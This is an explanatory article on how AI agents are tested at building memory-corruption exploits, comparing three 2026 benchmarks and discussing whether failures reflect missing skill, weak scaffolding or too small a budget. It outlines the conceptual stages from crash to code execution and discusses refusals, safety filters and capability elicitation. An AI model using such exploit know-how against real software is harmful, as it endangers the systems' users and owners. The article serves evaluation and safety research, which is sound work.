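# Why AI agents fail to build exploits: missing skill, weak scaffolding or too small a test budget

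## From a crash to control of memory, and how agents are tested on it

A memory-corruption bug is a programming mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Such bugs are common in software written in C and C++, because programmers using these languages have to check for themselves that data fits the space it goes into. An attacker who controls the program's input can sometimes use such a bug to take control of the whole machine. The input or code that does this is called an exploit, and building one against modern software has long been a job for specialists.

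AI agents now attempt the same job, and AI companies and university groups test how well they do it. Many agents can crash a program through a known bug but get stuck on the next step, making the bug do something useful to an attacker.

### What a crash lacks

A program's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and each cell's number is its address. The program stores everything there, including text, counts, the addresses of other data and the addresses of the code it will run next. Nothing in the cells marks where one item ends and the next begins, so the program has to keep track of this itself. A memory-corruption bug causes a mismatch between what the program has tracked and what is actually in memory.

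A crash is the usual result. The program reads a damaged value, treats it as an address, and tries to use a memory cell that does not exist or that it has no right to use. The processor reports a fault and the operating system shuts the program down. This is mostly of little use to the attacker. It may take a service offline for a while, but the attacker has not read a secret or run a command, and any changes they made to the program's memory are lost when it shuts down. Crashes are also easy to find in bulk with fuzzers, tools that feed a program generated inputs until something breaks, without analyzing what the bug could do.

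A trigger is an input that makes a bug occur, and a proof of concept (PoC) is a small program or file that demonstrates the bug. Although a PoC proves that someone can reach and reproduce the bug, it does not prove that an attacker could do harm with it, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. To do harm, the attacker needs a primitive, which is a reusable, controlled effect on memory, such as reading or writing a chosen address.

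### From trigger to control

An invented program that stores short messages can serve as an example. It keeps each message in memory as a character count followed by the characters. When a user asks for a message, the program reads the count and returns that many characters. A buffer for incoming data sits just in front of one message, and the code that fills it has a small arithmetic error that lets it write a few bytes past the buffer's end. An attack on this program would usually go through five stages.

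1. Reach the code. The attacker needs an input that makes the program run the faulty lines at all, which may take a particular setting or an odd sequence of requests.
2. Trigger the bug. The input overfills the buffer, and the surplus bytes land on whatever lies next door. If that was something vital, the program crashes. If not, it may carry on as though nothing had happened.
3. Gain a limited primitive. The attacker now picks the surplus bytes so that they replace the message's count, and the count for a 16-character message reads 4,000. The attacker asks for the message in the ordinary way. The program returns the 16 characters and then 3,984 bytes of whatever follows them in memory. Nothing crashes, so the attacker can ask again. But this only reads, and only forward from one spot.
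4. Gain general read and write. Some of the leaked bytes are addresses, and they give away where the program keeps its other data. With that map the attacker can corrupt an address instead of a count, so that the program reads from or writes to a place of the attacker's choosing.
5. Redirect execution. Some cells hold the address of the code to run next. A new address written there sends the program to code that suits the attacker.

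Real exploits can follow this pattern. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that used a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to overwrite the length field of a neighbouring object. An ordinary read request then returned stale kernel data, including an address that showed where the kernel was in memory. The stages typically come in this order, but not always. On Windows, for instance, an attacker can often look up the necessary kernel addresses through normal system calls, so a write primitive alone may be enough.

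An attacker can crash the message program just by sending too much data. To get the over-long read, the attacker has to work out what lies after the buffer while the program is running, arrange for a useful object to be there, and choose bytes that change the count without corrupting anything else. The attacker cannot work all this out from the source code alone, because the memory layout depends on what the program has stored and discarded up to that moment. A mistake of a few bytes causes another crash that may look exactly like the last one.

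Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that each stage requires different reasoning and technical skills. The bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, where Brumley also works, says that learning to get from a crash to full control takes years of specialised training. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of a bug in its V8 browser engine even when the bug is already public, which also suggests that writing the exploit is difficult.

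### Agents, turns and attempts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It works in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that provides tools, instructions and a loop. The scaffold lets the model compile a program or detect a crash, which it can't do by itself. The model writes a command, such as one to search the source code or run a test input under a debugger. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from the longer text with its next command. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are scaffolds.

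A turn is one pass around the loop, in which the agent reasons and then calls a tool. An attempt is a whole run, from a clean start until the agent succeeds, stops on its own or hits a limit. Testers set limits partly because attempts cost money. In the main condition of Lee and Brumley's test, the average run cost between $0.77 and about $204, depending on the model. The budget is how much the tester allows, measured in tokens, turns, tool calls, hours or dollars within an attempt, or in the number of attempts.

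### The gap

Agents that work on known memory bugs reach the trigger far more often than the primitive, a difference Jang and colleagues call the trigger-to-primitive gap. Anthropic reported a similar split in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained well behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them. There are three possible explanations for the gap. The model may be unable to do the reasoning about memory that the step requires (missing skill). It may be capable of the reasoning but hindered by poor tools, badly handled context or a clumsy loop (weak scaffolding). Or the test may have stopped too early, after too few tokens or attempts (under-elicitation). The strongest models have since closed much of the gap. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on one of the tests described below,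 though only 42.4% on another. For weaker models and harder bugs, it is still unclear which explanation is right, and this matters most when someone takes a failed test as evidence that a model is not dangerous.

### Three tests from 2026

Most older tests, including CyberGym, a 2025 collection of 1,507 bugs, could not have shown the gap because they graded agents only on whether they caused a crash. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), the UC Berkeley team that built CyberGym then found that a group at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy was planning the same next step, and the two groups created ExploitGym together. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Bugcrowd published ExploitBench the same year, and a University of Illinois group published KEX-bench.

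*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of these benchmarks. Its 898 bugs come from ordinary programs such as media libraries, from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and from the Linux kernel. ExploitBench covers 41 bugs, all in V8. KEX-bench covers 40 kernel bugs, half in Linux and half in Windows, and uses some of the Linux bugs for more than one task.

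| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench | KEX-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | 41 bugs in V8 | 25 Linux and 20 Windows kernel tasks |
| Hints | Description and triggering input, no patch | Description and patch, no triggering input | Description and patch, with or without a PoC |
| Goal | Code execution, all or nothing | 16 graded steps in five tiers | One named primitive per task |
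| Limit per attempt | Two hours | 300 turns | 200 tool calls (Linux) or 300 (Windows) |
| Attempts | One | Three, with results pooled | One |

### What the agent starts with

Wang and colleagues give the agent a working trigger, a description of the bug, the source code and the compiled program. By default, they withhold the patch (the code change that fixed the bug). Because the agent starts with a trigger, its failures nearly always come after that step, in the part of the job at issue. But the triggers vary a lot in how much they reveal. One of the V8 triggers stops only a debug build of the engine. In the ordinary build it produces a harmless error message, and the agent has to discover that the bug can corrupt memory.

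Some of the bugs in ExploitGym may not be exploitable. Many came from fuzzers, and Wang and colleagues do not have a finished exploit for every task. An unknown share of the failures may therefore be on tasks that cannot be solved. ExploitBench no longer has this problem, since GPT-6 Astra's full score implies that all 41 of its bugs can be exploited.

A patch points the agent to the faulty lines, and many V8 patches also include a test that triggers some of the bug's effects. Reaching the code then takes little more than careful reading, and Lee and Brumley treat this as the minimum. But the agent still has to build or adapt a trigger, so a weak agent can fail in ExploitBench before it gets to work on primitives.

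Jang and colleagues run every task two ways, with only the description and patch, and with a PoC as well. The difference between the two scores is a rough estimate of how much having to find the trigger lowers an agent's score. It is rough because a PoC often also reveals parts of the primitive, such as which objects must be adjacent or the order in which requests must arrive.

The tests also use different scaffolds. ExploitGym runs each model in the coding scaffold its provider recommends, with no special tools for exploit work, so nobody can tell how much of a failure is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. Lee and Brumley run every model in the same plain loop, with the same six tools and no context management. They then repeat the runs with coaching messages that tell the agent to submit its work or keep going, and they also test one model in its maker's own scaffold. KEX-bench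 combines several models with three scaffolds but gives all of them the same debugging and code-search tools.

Modern systems defend against exploits by shuffling the addresses of code and data each time a program starts, and compilers can plant secret values in memory that expose an overwrite. V8 adds a sandbox, which separates the memory for a web page's objects from the rest of the process. ExploitGym runs with defences of this kind off by default, while ExploitBench runs with all of them on. Without the sandbox, a primitive that gives limited read and write access among V8's own objects can be enough to reach the rest of the process, whereas with it the agent has to break out first. Lee and Brumley reckon that ExploitGym's default setting is roughly equal to the middle of ExploitBench's five tiers. The same work in V8 could therefore count as most of a success in ExploitGym but as stopping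 halfway in ExploitBench.

### What counts as success

In ExploitGym, an agent must obtain a flag, a secret string that the harness generates afresh and stores where only unauthorised code execution can reach it. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the intended bug. This judging seems reliable. On 58 runs that human experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and another agreed on 56. But an agent that takes over the target through a different bug, perhaps one it found itself, still counts as having failed.

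Wang and colleagues give credit only for capturing the flag, which they list as a limitation of their work. An agent that turns a trigger into reading and writing at any address but fails at the last redirection gets the same score as one that never got past the crash or one that refused the task on safety grounds. Someone has to read the transcripts to find out whether an agent failed at the primitive or elsewhere.

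Lee and Brumley built their test to avoid this. They split the job into 16 steps, which they call flags (nothing to do with ExploitGym's secret strings), and number the tiers downward:

- Tier 5 has two flags for reaching the patched function and the patched lines.
- Tier 4 has three for triggering the bug, which the grader detects by running the same input on the faulty and the repaired engine.
- Tier 3 has four for primitives that work inside the V8 sandbox.
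- Tier 2 has five for general primitives: reading and writing anywhere in the process, and finding out where three regions of memory lie.
- Tier 1 has two, for redirecting execution and for running code of the agent's choice.

The grader does not use an AI judge. To check a read primitive, for example, it hides a random number in memory, passes the address to the agent's code and checks whether the code returns that number. It runs this test three times, rearranging memory between runs, so a lucky hit or an address copied from a public write-up gets no credit. A real exploit that works only two times in three may also get no credit.

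This grading shows how far an agent got before it failed, but Tier 4 is less reliable for some bugs. Bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, often make the engine produce wrong code without any memory fault. The Tier 4 checks tend to miss this, so a missing trigger flag does not prove that the agent failed to trigger such a bug. A model's results also depend on how they are summarized. One can count the bugs on which a model reached a given tier or, as the research group Epoch AI does, take the average share of the 16 flags. A model that always crashes the engine but never goes further would have a tolerable average but score zero on a count of bugs where it reached the top tier.

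To pass a KEX-bench task, an agent must achieve the primitive that the task names. There are five: leaking the kernel's address, taking control of the instruction pointer (which decides what code runs next), reading a planted object in kernel memory, overwriting one, or writing to an arbitrary address. The verifier plants random values or picks a random target for each run and accepts only the exact effect. A crash does not count as success, but the logs record it, so Jang and colleagues can separate failures that came before a crash from those that came after it.

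The grade for each task is still pass or fail, so an agent that finds a way to read memory when the task calls for a write gets no credit. The arbitrary write occurs only in the Windows tasks, and the other four primitives occur only in the Linux ones. Agents may therefore score low on the arbitrary write because the primitive itself is hard, because Windows is harder for them, or because they lack source code for Windows drivers. Jang and colleagues rightly don't choose among these explanations.

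### When the attempt ends

A test needs a limit after which an unfinished attempt counts as a failure, and each of the three groups measures effort in a different unit. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because a model gets less done in two hours if its provider is slow that day. They point to a roughly eightfold spread in turns between models in ExploitGym. They think a dollar limit would be no better, because prices differ about tenfold between leading models.

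The objection is fair, but the eightfold figure overstates it. The figure appears to compare GPT-5.4, with 444 model calls per task, with Claude Opus 4.7, with 54. Opus 4.7 used only 14 minutes of its two hours on average, because it often concluded early that the bug could not be exploited. Calls per minute are a better comparison, and in Wang and colleagues' figures they range from about two for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to a little over five for GPT-5.5. A slow model in ExploitGym therefore has a real handicap, since it can make perhaps two fifths as many calls as a fast one in the same time.

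A turn limit also favors some models over others. By Lee and Brumley's count, the amount of text a model produces per turn varies about threefold across models. A model that reasons at length and then runs one long script gets more out of 300 turns than an equally able model that takes small steps and checks each one. The limit has already distorted at least one result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI built a version with 20 newer bugs because models may have seen the 41 public ones in training. OpenAI later said that the 300-turn limit had roughly halved one model's score on this version.

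KEX-bench counts tool calls, and a brief look at a source file counts the same as running a finished exploit. An agent that reads the kernel source in many small pieces can use up 200 calls while it is still learning how the code is organized. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that equal call limits do not mean equal resources, and they allow more calls on Windows than on Linux.

Chance also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues and Jang and colleagues both score one attempt per task in their main results, so a failure may be bad luck. Within that attempt, an agent in KEX-bench may submit as many candidates as its calls allow. Lee and Brumley run three attempts and pool the flags, which favors the model and measures the best it can do rather than how often it succeeds. Pooling can even credit a model with a read from one run and a write from another when no single run had both.

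The time limits also vary between experiments. Wang and colleagues gave two models six hours in a follow-up experiment. OpenAI removed the time limit for the ExploitGym scores it published in September 2026, but said its models are fast enough that this makes little difference.

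## Three explanations, defined and told apart

A failed exploit test looks the same whichever of the three explanations is true. To tell them apart, one has to know how the result would change if someone altered one part of the test and left the rest alone. An agent's chance of success on a bug depends on four things:

P(success | model, scaffold, budget, information)

The information is whatever the agent receives at the start, such as a description of the bug, the patch or a working trigger. A benchmark score estimates P for a single combination of the four. If a model scores close to zero there, the three explanations predict different results elsewhere:

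- Missing skill: P stays near zero with every realistic scaffold and every realistic budget.
- Weak scaffolding: P rises when the tester changes only the scaffold.
- Under-elicitation: P rises when the tester changes only the budget, by allowing more attempts or more tokens.

The model stays fixed throughout, and so does the information it is given, because a tester can make any task easy by giving away enough of the answer. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures the effect of such information. It defines a model's capability at one step as its chance of success when the tester supplies correct results for the earlier steps, and compares this with its chance when the tester supplies nothing or wrong results. KEX-bench's two versions of each task, with and without a PoC, allow a similar comparison.

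The tester has to make the change on purpose, because comparing runs that happened to differ can mislead badly. An agent stops when it succeeds, while a failing one may continue until it reaches the limit, so long runs can fail more often than short ones even if every extra turn helped.

Raising a limit also doesn't always make an agent do more work. Claude Opus 4.7 usually stopped long before ExploitGym's time limit, so a longer limit would probably have made little difference. If prompting it to continue would have led to an exploit, weak scaffolding explains the failure, even though the model did too little work.

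One well-run comparison can show that weak scaffolding or under-elicitation caused a failure. Missing skill is harder to establish because it means the model would fail in every realistic setup, including ones nobody has built yet. A single genuine success refutes that claim, although repeated failures make it more likely.

### What counts as realistic

If the definition left out the word "realistic", no model would count as lacking skill. Given an unlimited budget, even a program that prints random bytes would eventually print a working exploit, although it would need about 10^2408 tries on average if the exploit were 1,000 bytes long and only one version worked. Any model would also succeed if its scaffold already contained a finished exploit.

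Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement. In an example protocol, METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, says a tester hasn't tried hard enough if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance. METR also sets minimum spending on computation at twice what human labour would cost for the same task. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the UK AI Security Institute describes a more ambitious standard, the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach, and admits that its own methods were still a long way from it.

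Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* draws the line according to which attackers the testers are worried about. The testers stand in for those attackers, so they should be at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors could stand in for lone terrorists, but not for everyone who might tinker with a model that anyone can download.

This last approach seems the most useful for exploits, since attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies with their own exploit developers. But the same failure can then count as missing skill if the attacker is a hobbyist and as weak scaffolding if it is an agency. The explanation can also change without any change to the model, because hobbyists can use a better scaffold once someone publishes it. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes found hidden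 abilities in models long after release. A claim of missing skill therefore needs to specify the attacker and the date.

### The wide and narrow senses of under-elicitation

Evaluators use "elicitation" broadly to mean getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) includes prompts, tools, agent scaffolds, choosing the best of several answers, and setups in which copies of a model criticise each other. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) also include fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. The guidelines are meant to produce a score that reflects what the model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement".

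The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could show after work to draw out its abilities. The term is used broadly. When METR (2024) estimated the gap for agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it counted gains from OpenAI's own post-training as well as from METR's prompts, tools and extra computation. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) uses the term for differences between scaffolds.

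In this wide sense, a test under-elicits whenever the model scores below what it can do, and weak scaffolding is one of the causes. This definition is enough to warn that a score may be too low, but it doesn't help explain why, because it combines two problems with different remedies. Anyone with money can raise a token limit by changing a number, whereas a better scaffold takes expertise to build, though others can copy it afterwards. From here on, "under-elicitation" means only that the test allowed too few attempts or tokens.

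Scaffold and budget are still hard to tell apart in some cases. One of METR's scaffolds had the model propose eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on human ratings, picked the best. This roughly doubled the tokens needed for the same number of steps. If such a scaffold beats a plain loop given the same total number of tokens, the gain is due to the scaffold, but if it does better only when it uses more tokens, the gain is at least partly due to budget.

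A bigger budget can also require a different scaffold. A model can read only so much text at once, so beyond a certain point extra turns help only if the scaffold shortens the record of earlier ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests with larger token budgets in one basic scaffold, but the larger budgets came with automatic shortening and repeated resubmission, so any gain can be attributed only to the three combined.

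### A scaffold that contains a recipe

An agent that always failed may begin to succeed after a tester adds a written guide to exploitation to the prompt. The guide may have led the model to use an ability it already had, or it may have supplied the hard part of the solution.

METR's guidelines call a failure "spurious" if the model lacks a few general facts and one piece of text included in every prompt would fix this. They say the tester should repair such failures. If the model needs a different hint for each task, the failure is "real". Under this rule, an explanation of how the debugger works is part of the scaffold, while a list of steps for a particular bug counts as information about the task.

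Hints for a particular task can still be informative. *STaD* (2026) describes giving models intermediate results in mathematics and reasoning problems. Scores rose on all three benchmarks, which the paper attributes to the supplied steps and not to any improvement in the models. Similarly, if an agent builds an exploit only after the tester tells it which object to place next to the buffer, it has shown that it can do the rest and given some evidence that it lacks the skill to choose the object.

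Many guides lie somewhere in between. A public write-up of a technique may help with dozens of V8 bugs and be useless on the Windows kernel. One check is to write the guide using one set of bugs and test it on another. AISI separates its tasks this way because reusing them can make a model look more capable than it is. Another check is to put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If it succeeds about as often as the stronger one, the guide supplies most of the skill. The difference doesn't matter to an attacker, though, because anyone who can download the guide can use it with the model.

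Scaffolds can supply computation as well as knowledge. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to match, without a scaffold, what a teacher achieved with one. Models of the teacher's size performed worse than the teacher with its scaffold, but larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper's theoretical result assumes that some search problems, similar to finding a route through a network, are too hard for circuits of fixed depth. If they are, a scaffold that runs a search procedure can solve problems that a model cannot solve with only brief reasoning.

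An exploit scaffold might, for instance, include a tool that tries thousands of memory arrangements and reports which ones put a useful object beside the buffer. If the tool works on bugs its builder never saw, its absence counts as weak scaffolding, even if the model could never do that search in its own reasoning. Human exploit developers also rely on tools, and nobody concludes from this that they lack the skill.

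### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so none of the comparisons above cover it. Suppose a model fails with every scaffold and budget, then succeeds after training on five examples. This doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, even if five examples seem too few to teach it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give a more careful version of this argument. Before training, they note, a hidden ability and an absent one can look exactly alike. The difference lies in how much information the training has to put into the model. To measure it, they record how badly the model predicts each correct answer just before it trains on that answer, counted in bits. They add up these counts and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

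excess description length = (total bits over n training examples) − n × (average bits per new example after training)

Two invented models both start at 3 bits per answer and end at 1. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example. Over ten examples it needs 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 bits, and subtracting the 10 × 1 bits it would need at its final rate leaves 2. The second improves by 0.2 bits per example, so it needs 3.0 + 2.8 + … + 1.2 = 21 bits, which leaves 11 after the same subtraction. The models have the same starting and final scores, but the first absorbed far less information from the examples. Donoway and colleagues read a small amount of absorbed information as a sign of elicitation and a large amount as a sign of teaching.

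A single example can be enough when it only has to show the model which of its abilities to use. A model given "2 + 2" might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that uses the same measure, reports that a few bits in one example were often enough to reach a large share of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could recover up to half the gain from full fine-tuning.

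The kind of training does not show whether it created a capability or elicited an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that imitating good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced, while training by reward may only make existing behaviour more frequent. The measurement also depends on the training method, and Donoway and colleagues report results only for arithmetic and reasoning tasks, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Nobody seems to have applied the measurement to exploit development.

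In a test of danger, whether a skill counts as missing again depends on who the attacker is. An attacker who has stolen a model's weights can use a skill that fine-tuning on five examples unlocks, but one who can only send prompts may never reach it, so for them the skill is missing in practice.

### Losing track of memory after 200 turns

The heap is the memory where a program puts new objects as it runs. Suppose an agent discovers at turn 40 that a useful object sits right after a buffer on the heap. At turn 160 it makes the program discard that object. At turn 200 it writes past the end of the buffer as though the object were still there, and the program crashes.

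An agent's failure to use earlier information could come from poor reasoning or poor context management, and METR's guidelines cover both. They list trouble using information from earlier in the context as a "real" failure. They class losing important information because the scaffold summarised or dropped part of the record as a "tradeoff", because a fix may help on some tasks and hurt on others. The "real" category does not match missing skill exactly, since it also includes failures that a scaffold could fix, but only with a lot of work. METR calls its categories informed guesses and had not tested them when it wrote the guidelines.

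The record of the run can help separate weak scaffolding from missing skill. If the scaffold had deleted turn 160, the model had no way of knowing about the change, and its reasoning may have been fine. If turn 160 was still there, the model overlooked it, but this does not prove missing skill. A scaffold that printed a fresh map of the heap before every write might prevent the mistake, and the failure would then count as weak scaffolding. Missing skill becomes the better explanation only if the agent has a correct, current map and still miscalculates. An agent can fail in both ways in a single run.

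An agent that fails because it forgot its earlier work may have weak scaffolding rather than missing skill. A human expert who forgot what they had done an hour ago would seem less skilled, but human experts also take notes, and an attacker could realistically give a model a way to do the same. If the model would succeed with that help, the failure should be attributed to scaffolding.

### One success in 1,000 attempts

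If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in 1,000, that chance is 0.3% with three attempts, as in ExploitBench, and 63% with a thousand.

Researchers who study training have reason not to call occasional success a skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), whose title does not refer to memory primitives, sorts tasks into those a model has practically no chance of solving, those it solves reliably, and an unstable group in between. It counts only reliable success as stable capability, to exclude lucky guesses. An attacker can be less strict, because it is usually obvious when an exploit has worked, and a working exploit can often be reused.

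Whether a success rate of one in 1,000 is usable therefore depends on the price of a run. If a specialist would charge $8,000 for the exploit, METR's minimum budget of twice the human cost is $16,000. That buys more than 20,000 attempts with the cheapest model in ExploitBench, at $0.77 a run, and success is practically certain. With the most expensive model, at about $204 a run, it buys 78 attempts, and the chance of success is about 7.5%, which makes the same rate close to useless. If more attempts within a realistic budget would bring success, the failure in a short test is under-elicitation by definition, even if the agent's reasoning was clumsy.

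The kind of luck also matters. An agent may guess an address correctly by chance, but ExploitBench's repeated checks catch most of these cases. Or the agent may find the right plan only once in 1,000 attempts and then carry it out properly, which is much closer to a skill. A rate of one in 1,000 across many different bugs may just mean that one bug was easy.

### More than one explanation at once

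On a single task, missing skill rules out weak scaffolding and too small a budget, since P cannot both stay near zero and rise. But each stage of an exploit can have its own problem. An agent might lack the debugger it needs to build the limited primitive, have too few turns to build the general one, and be unable to work out how to redirect execution.

In that case the last problem hides the others. The chance of a full exploit is roughly the product of the chances of passing each stage. If a debugger raises the chance of getting the limited primitive from 5% to 80%, but the chance of redirecting execution is zero, the final score is zero with or without it. A tester who looked only at that score would conclude that the debugger made no difference. Conversely, if poor tools stop 95% of runs at the limited primitive, the tester learns very little about whether the model could have done the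 rest.

A shortage of skill, scaffolding or budget can also look like a shortage of one of the others. An agent that uses up its calls searching the kernel source seems to have had too small a budget, but a better code-search tool might have been enough. In Starace's tests, agents with more structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls and, on the harder questions, recovered from mistakes more often. A better scaffold can therefore let an agent do more with the same budget. Extra attempts can also make up for weak reasoning, as in the case of one success in 1,000 attempts.

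Sometimes neither change helps much alone. These invented success rates are for one model on one bug:

| | 200 turns | 2,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scaffold | 1% | 2% |
| Scaffold that manages long records | 2% | 40% |

Changing only the scaffold adds one percentage point, and so does changing only the budget. A tester who tried each in turn might wrongly conclude that the agent lacks skill, so some experiments have to vary both together. Definitions based on changing one thing at a time do not cover this case well, and it is best described as a joint shortage of scaffolding and budget.

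The right explanation can also differ between models on the same tasks. Starace compared three scaffolds on questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work. On the harder questions, after excluding runs affected by a software fault, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6 for GPT-5.5. The plain scaffold had slightly different tools from the other two, so the scaffold's loop may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low score in the worst scaffold would be much stronger evidence of weak scaffolding for Claude Opus 4.7 than for GPT-5.5.

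The explanation can also differ between bugs for the same model. The model may fail on a Windows driver because the scaffold has no good tool for reading compiled code, and on a V8 bug because it cannot work out how to escape the sandbox. A single failure is weak evidence for either explanation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation, not yet a diagnosis, because random variation, unclear wording or a grading fault could have caused it. It looks instead for patterns across groups of similar tasks. For exploit tests, a sensible group might be one type of bug in one kind of program with the same defences switched on. An average over the whole benchmark can mix groups in which the agent fails for different reasons.

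## Failures and successes that none of the three explains

An agent can fail an exploit test without really attempting it, or because the bug allows nothing worse than a crash. It can also pass by looking up the answer. Such results are poor evidence about skill, scaffolding or budget, so a tester has to identify and exclude them before comparing the three explanations. They can be common, since perhaps a third of the tasks in ExploitGym have no solution.

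### Refusals and safety filters

Developers restrict dangerous requests by training the model to decline them and by running separate filters that can block a conversation. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests under programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic switch off the filters for approved security researchers, but the trained refusals remained. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1 declined 23.

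When switched back on for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's default filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent had called any tools. In the other runs, the agent made 4.4 model requests on average and never got beyond initial exploration. The same model had built 120 working exploits with the filters off. A tester who saw only the filtered score could easily have attributed it to missing skill.

Testers correct for refusals in different ways. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out of the calculation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on that document, quotes OpenAI as saying that it counts refusals as successes in some of its own tests to obtain an upper bound.

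GPT-5.4's published score in ExploitGym is 6.0%. It rises to 6.3% if refused tasks are excluded and to 10.0% if every refusal counts as a success. For GLM-5.1, the corresponding figures are 0.4%, 0.5% and 3.0%. Excluding refused tasks is reasonable only if they were about as hard as the rest. GLM-5.1 refused almost six times as many tasks as it solved, so its score depends heavily on that assumption.

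### Agents that give up

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often decided early that a bug was not exploitable and stopped. Opus 4.7 built 7 exploits, while the older Opus 4.6 built 15. With one attempt per task, chance may explain some of that gap. Chance is less likely to explain the gap in flags captured by any route, including through the wrong bug, where Opus 4.7 captured 9 and Opus 4.6 captured 36.

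The run times also suggest that Opus 4.7 gave up quickly. Its successful runs averaged 22 minutes, while all its runs averaged 14. For Opus 4.6, successful runs averaged 18 minutes and all runs averaged 67, because it kept working on tasks it never solved.

This could be a habit of stopping where another model would carry on. Wang and colleagues saw some agents that decided the assigned bug was harmless but kept going and looked for a different one, in a few cases by running a fuzzer.

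But the verdict is also a claim about how the bug affects memory, and it may be wrong. GPT-5.4 got past the V8 trigger that produces only a harmless error message. To test whether the type of object mattered, it tried another type, and the engine read memory it shouldn't have. It had a full exploit after 71 minutes. If an agent stopped early because it took the error message as proof that the bug was harmless, it misjudged the bug's effect on memory, which is some evidence of missing skill.

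The scaffold is also at fault if a prompt to continue would have been enough. But both Claude models ran in Claude Code, so the scaffold alone probably doesn't explain why the newer one did worse. Disposition seems the best explanation for most of the difference, though misjudged bugs probably account for some of it.

Some of the agents' verdicts that a bug was unexploitable were presumably correct. ExploitGym gives no credit for a correct verdict, although a defender deciding what to patch first would want to know it. A simple way to check a verdict is to see whether any other agent exploited the same bug, which would prove the verdict wrong.

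Jang and colleagues count early stopping in KEX-bench as one of three failure modes:

- Incorrect exploit logic: the agent's code runs but never reaches the bug.
- Crash without primitive: the agent causes a fault but not the effect the task requires.
- Early termination: the agent stops with the task unfinished and tool calls left.

Incorrect logic and early termination were the most common failure modes in the runs without a PoC. The modes overlap, since an agent can crash the kernel and then quit, so the counts can't be read as shares of all failures. The first two modes describe how far the agent got, while early termination describes only how the run ended, not why.

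Agents also stopped early when they had a PoC. In 130 of 195 failed Linux runs, the agent submitted at least one candidate to the verifier but used less than 90% of its calls. The same happened in 37 of 187 failed Windows runs.

### Bugs that may not be exploitable

Together, all the ExploitGym runs that Wang and colleagues report, including the six-hour ones, solved 239 of the 898 tasks (27%). The other 659 could have been impossible or just hard.

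OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 42.4% of the benchmark, or about 368 tasks, since the model's system card describes a revised version with 869. At least 130 or so tasks that no earlier run had solved were therefore hard but solvable.

The only estimate of the share of ExploitGym tasks that are solvable seems to be an informal one. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by an analyst who has covered ExploitGym for Epoch AI, reports that the benchmark's authors put the share at 60–70% in an email. This figure is for the standard setting, with defences off, and the share is probably lower with defences on. The post doesn't explain how the benchmark's authors arrived at the figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

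A score over all tasks is the solvable share multiplied by the score on solvable tasks. If the estimate is right for both versions of the benchmark, it changes three of the published scores as follows:

| | Score on all tasks | Score on solvable tasks | Share of failures on unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.4–2.8% | 31–41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | 25–29% | 36–48% |
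| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 61–71% | 52–69% |

The correction makes little difference for a weak model, which fails nearly everything either way. For GPT-6 Astra, more than half of the failures would be on tasks that no model could pass, so those failures are not evidence of its limits. Unsolvable tasks also cap the success rate any model can reach. If a model's success rate levels off at 65% as its budget grows, it may have run out of solvable tasks.

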